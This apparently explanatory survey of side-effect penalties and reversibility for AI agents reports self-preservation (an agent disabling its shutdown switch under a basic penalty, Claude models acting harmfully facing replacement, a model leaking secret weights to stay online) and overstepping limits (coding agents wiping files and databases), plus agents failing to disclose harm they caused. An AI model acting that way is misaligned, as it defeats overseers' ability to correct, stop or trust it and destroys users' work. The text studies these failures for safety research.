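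Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced the stepwise baseline and another way of measuring side effects, *attainable utility preservation*. Their reasoning is close to Arrow and Fisher's. Designers may discover later that they gave an agent the wrong goal, and correcting it won't help if the agent has already made the right goal impossible to achieve. Since the designers don't yet know the right goal, the agent should preserve its ability to achieve many different goals.

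The designers give the agent some extra goals, which it does not pursue. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

Suppose an agent with three extra goals could score 10, 8 and 6 on them after doing nothing, and 10, 3 and 7 after pushing a crate into a corner. The absolute differences add up to a penalty of 0 + 5 + 1 = 6. The agent divides this by 24, the total it could score after doing nothing, and multiplies the result by a weight. With the researchers' usual weight of 0.67, pushing the crate reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17, compared with a reward of 1 for finishing the task. In their small grid environments, five randomly generated goals were enough to make agents more careful.

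The formula penalizes gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve goals, so that it also covers attempts to avoid shutdown. If people are about to switch an agent off, disabling the switch makes it better able to achieve nearly every goal. If the formula counted only losses, the agent could do this without penalty.

Even so, the basic formula handles the switch badly. Suppose that staying on is the only extra goal, worth 1 per step, and that the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now improves its prospects by only 1. The improvement over actually shutting down is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.996, as in the experiments, that is 250. The agent that used the basic formula disabled its switch.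 Predicting what would happen if the agent kept doing nothing corrects the figure, because the agent shuts down in that future.

Another limitation is that these measures concern the agent's own options. An agent could ruin a stranger's livelihood without losing any ability to pursue its extra goals. In a comment on Krakovna's post, Turner said that breaking vases on the other side of the planet would not show up in the agent's calculations. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes a similar criticism and puts avoiding harm to the people affected ahead of the agent's own objective.

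### Language-model agents

Most of this work used simple boards on which researchers could calculate every possible future. Some later papers use its methods. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline because that baseline penalises each action only once. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts Turner's penalty for language models by replacing the extra goals with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models.

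Much recent research on language-model agents examines whether they stop before doing something irreversible. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and Li, 2025) found that models would often identify a command to delete everything on a computer as dangerous, but might still run such commands when working as agents. Adding a separate checker that reviewed an abstract description of what the agent was about to do reduced risky actions by 55.3 per cent.

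In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents refrain from acting when they should. They built an automated system that generated 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record, so the agent should complete one and either refuse the other or ask a question. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of 17 models available by mid-2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5 per cent, and 13 scored below 50 per cent.

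Some agents reported problems only after acting. For example, when asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight before finding out that there was no suitable seat. Checking for a seat first would have taken almost no effort, so this is the same mistake as in the example of the act worth 100 or −60. The model's ability to do ordinary tasks was largely independent of its ability to refrain from acting.

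Looking first is not always safe, however. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built 60 imaginary worlds in which an agent can read records and then travel back in time once. Whatever the agent has read stays true, so reading a record may settle the fact it needs to change. The father in Dummett's example was in a similar position, since his prayer for his son made sense only while he did not know whether the son had survived. DeepSeek Flash rarely read the record that settled the fact it needed to change. Four other models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, read it in between a quarter and three-quarters of their attempts.

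Three of those four played perfectly when reading settled nothing, so they could solve the underlying problem. A one-sentence reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of their mistakes, and repeating it on every record prevented most of them. The models could work out what reading would settle, but did not reliably do so unless something prompted them at the time. Real tasks seldom involve time travel, but learning something can remove options in ordinary life too. For example, a manager who learns the names behind anonymous job applications can no longer judge them blind.

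### Accidents and undo buttons

Coding agents have already destroyed users' data. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, describes several users' reports about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One said the agent had wiped nearly every file on his computer during a clean-up, and another lost a working database when it ran destructive tests on its own initiative. In all the reported cases, the user had given the agent full access, with no barrier around it and no approval required.

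OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reported that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits the user had made during the task. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. The model scored 0.88 on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, compared with 0.76 for the previous model, according to figures reproduced by OwnYourAI. OpenAI later found that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions.

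Other groups have tried to establish in advance what an agent could undo. The theoretical paper *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that once an agent has done something with no exact inverse, it can't avoid the extra work of making up for it, however intelligent it is. Designers can only provide better tools or leave the irreversible steps until last. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that plans a sequence of recovery steps before an action is taken, so that someone can inspect them before approving the action.

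In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. R0 actions only read information. After an R1 action, the agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and after an R2 action it can get close enough for the user to accept the difference. R4 includes any action the system does not recognise. It also includes sending content to outsiders, because deleting a message does not make people forget it. By default, the agent must ask for approval before taking an action classed R2 or higher.

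An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if there is a full record of that state, the agent has the authority to put it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. In a draft list of 536 tools, 333 were rated R0, and 115 of the other 203 were rated R4. Such ratings are hard to agree on. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI system's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were higher.

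The two researchers also tested what happens when an agent undoes its work after someone else has made changes. In one test, an agent edited a document and another writer then added a paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's edit and the new paragraph. In another, deleting a table the agent had added to a database also deleted a row someone had put in it later. This was a perfect repair when measured against the database's starting state, although it destroyed someone's work.

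Asking for approval also has a downside. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to recordings of agents, including 29 successful attacks that they could trace to a particular action. Their system would have asked for approval before all 29, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have done so before 18. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, their system would have asked 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. Their system would have flagged the 11 additional attacks because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result depends heavily on that assumption.

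### After the damage is done

These studies mostly concern what an agent does before or during a harmful action, so we have to infer what it would do afterwards. Suppose an agent has deleted the only copy of a shop's order records. The deletion can't be undone, but most of the harm might still be prevented, because customers have not yet missed their deliveries.

An agent with the stepwise baseline has already been penalized for the harm. Unless its task includes cleaning up, it has no reason to reconstruct the orders or to tell anyone. Telling the owner might even add to its penalty, because the owner would probably interrupt the agent's work, and Turner's penalty counts that interruption as a change from what would have happened if the agent had said nothing. So an agent that disregards settled harm may fail to repair or disclose it.

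An agent with the inaction baseline is still penalized for the difference it has made, so it has a reason to reconstruct the orders. But it may take the repair too far, overwriting new orders to restore the old ones or tracking down copies of a leaked document long after everyone has read it. It may also not disclose what happened. If the agent had never acted, the owner would not be worrying about lost records, so repairing the damage without telling the owner would bring the world closer to the baseline than telling them would.

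It seems better to separate the event from its effects. The agent would accept that the records are gone and work on whatever it can still prevent. Designers would probably have to reward disclosure directly, since none of the three baselines does so. They would also have to specify whose later work the agent must leave alone, which was the purpose of OpenAI's training with the simulated user.

### Keeping a retired model's weights

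Shutdown can also be more or less reversible. A language model's *weights* are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model again. A company that switches a model off can therefore restart it later, unless it has deleted the only copy of the weights.

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic gave four reasons. Some users are attached to particular models, and researchers may want to study old ones. Models might also have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic called the most speculative reason. And in tests, some Claude models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and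 had no other recourse.

The case for keeping a model's weights is much like the case for leaving wilderness alone. Storage is cheap, nobody yet knows whether models have interests that matter, and a company can delete the weights later but cannot recover them once they are deleted. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's promise, which he said went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies, and wanted more work on keeping old models accessible.

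The commitment leaves open whether a retired model will be run again. Karhu's patient wakes up after a hundred years in the freezer, but Anthropic has not promised to run its retired models again. It has also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, though it hasn't promised to act on them. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, but paying users can still talk to it, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company did not commit to doing the same for other models, because the cost rises with each model it keeps running.

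It is unclear whether promising to keep a model's weights makes the model less likely to resist shutdown. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) describes a model whose goal was to avoid going offline for ten minutes. In a fictional test, it protected that goal in 24 of 30 runs by sending a company's secret model weights to an outsider, even though the shutdown was completely reversible. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's models, by contrast, accepted being wiped to make way for a better system. A direct test would give models the same reason to resist and tell only half of them that the company would keep their weights.
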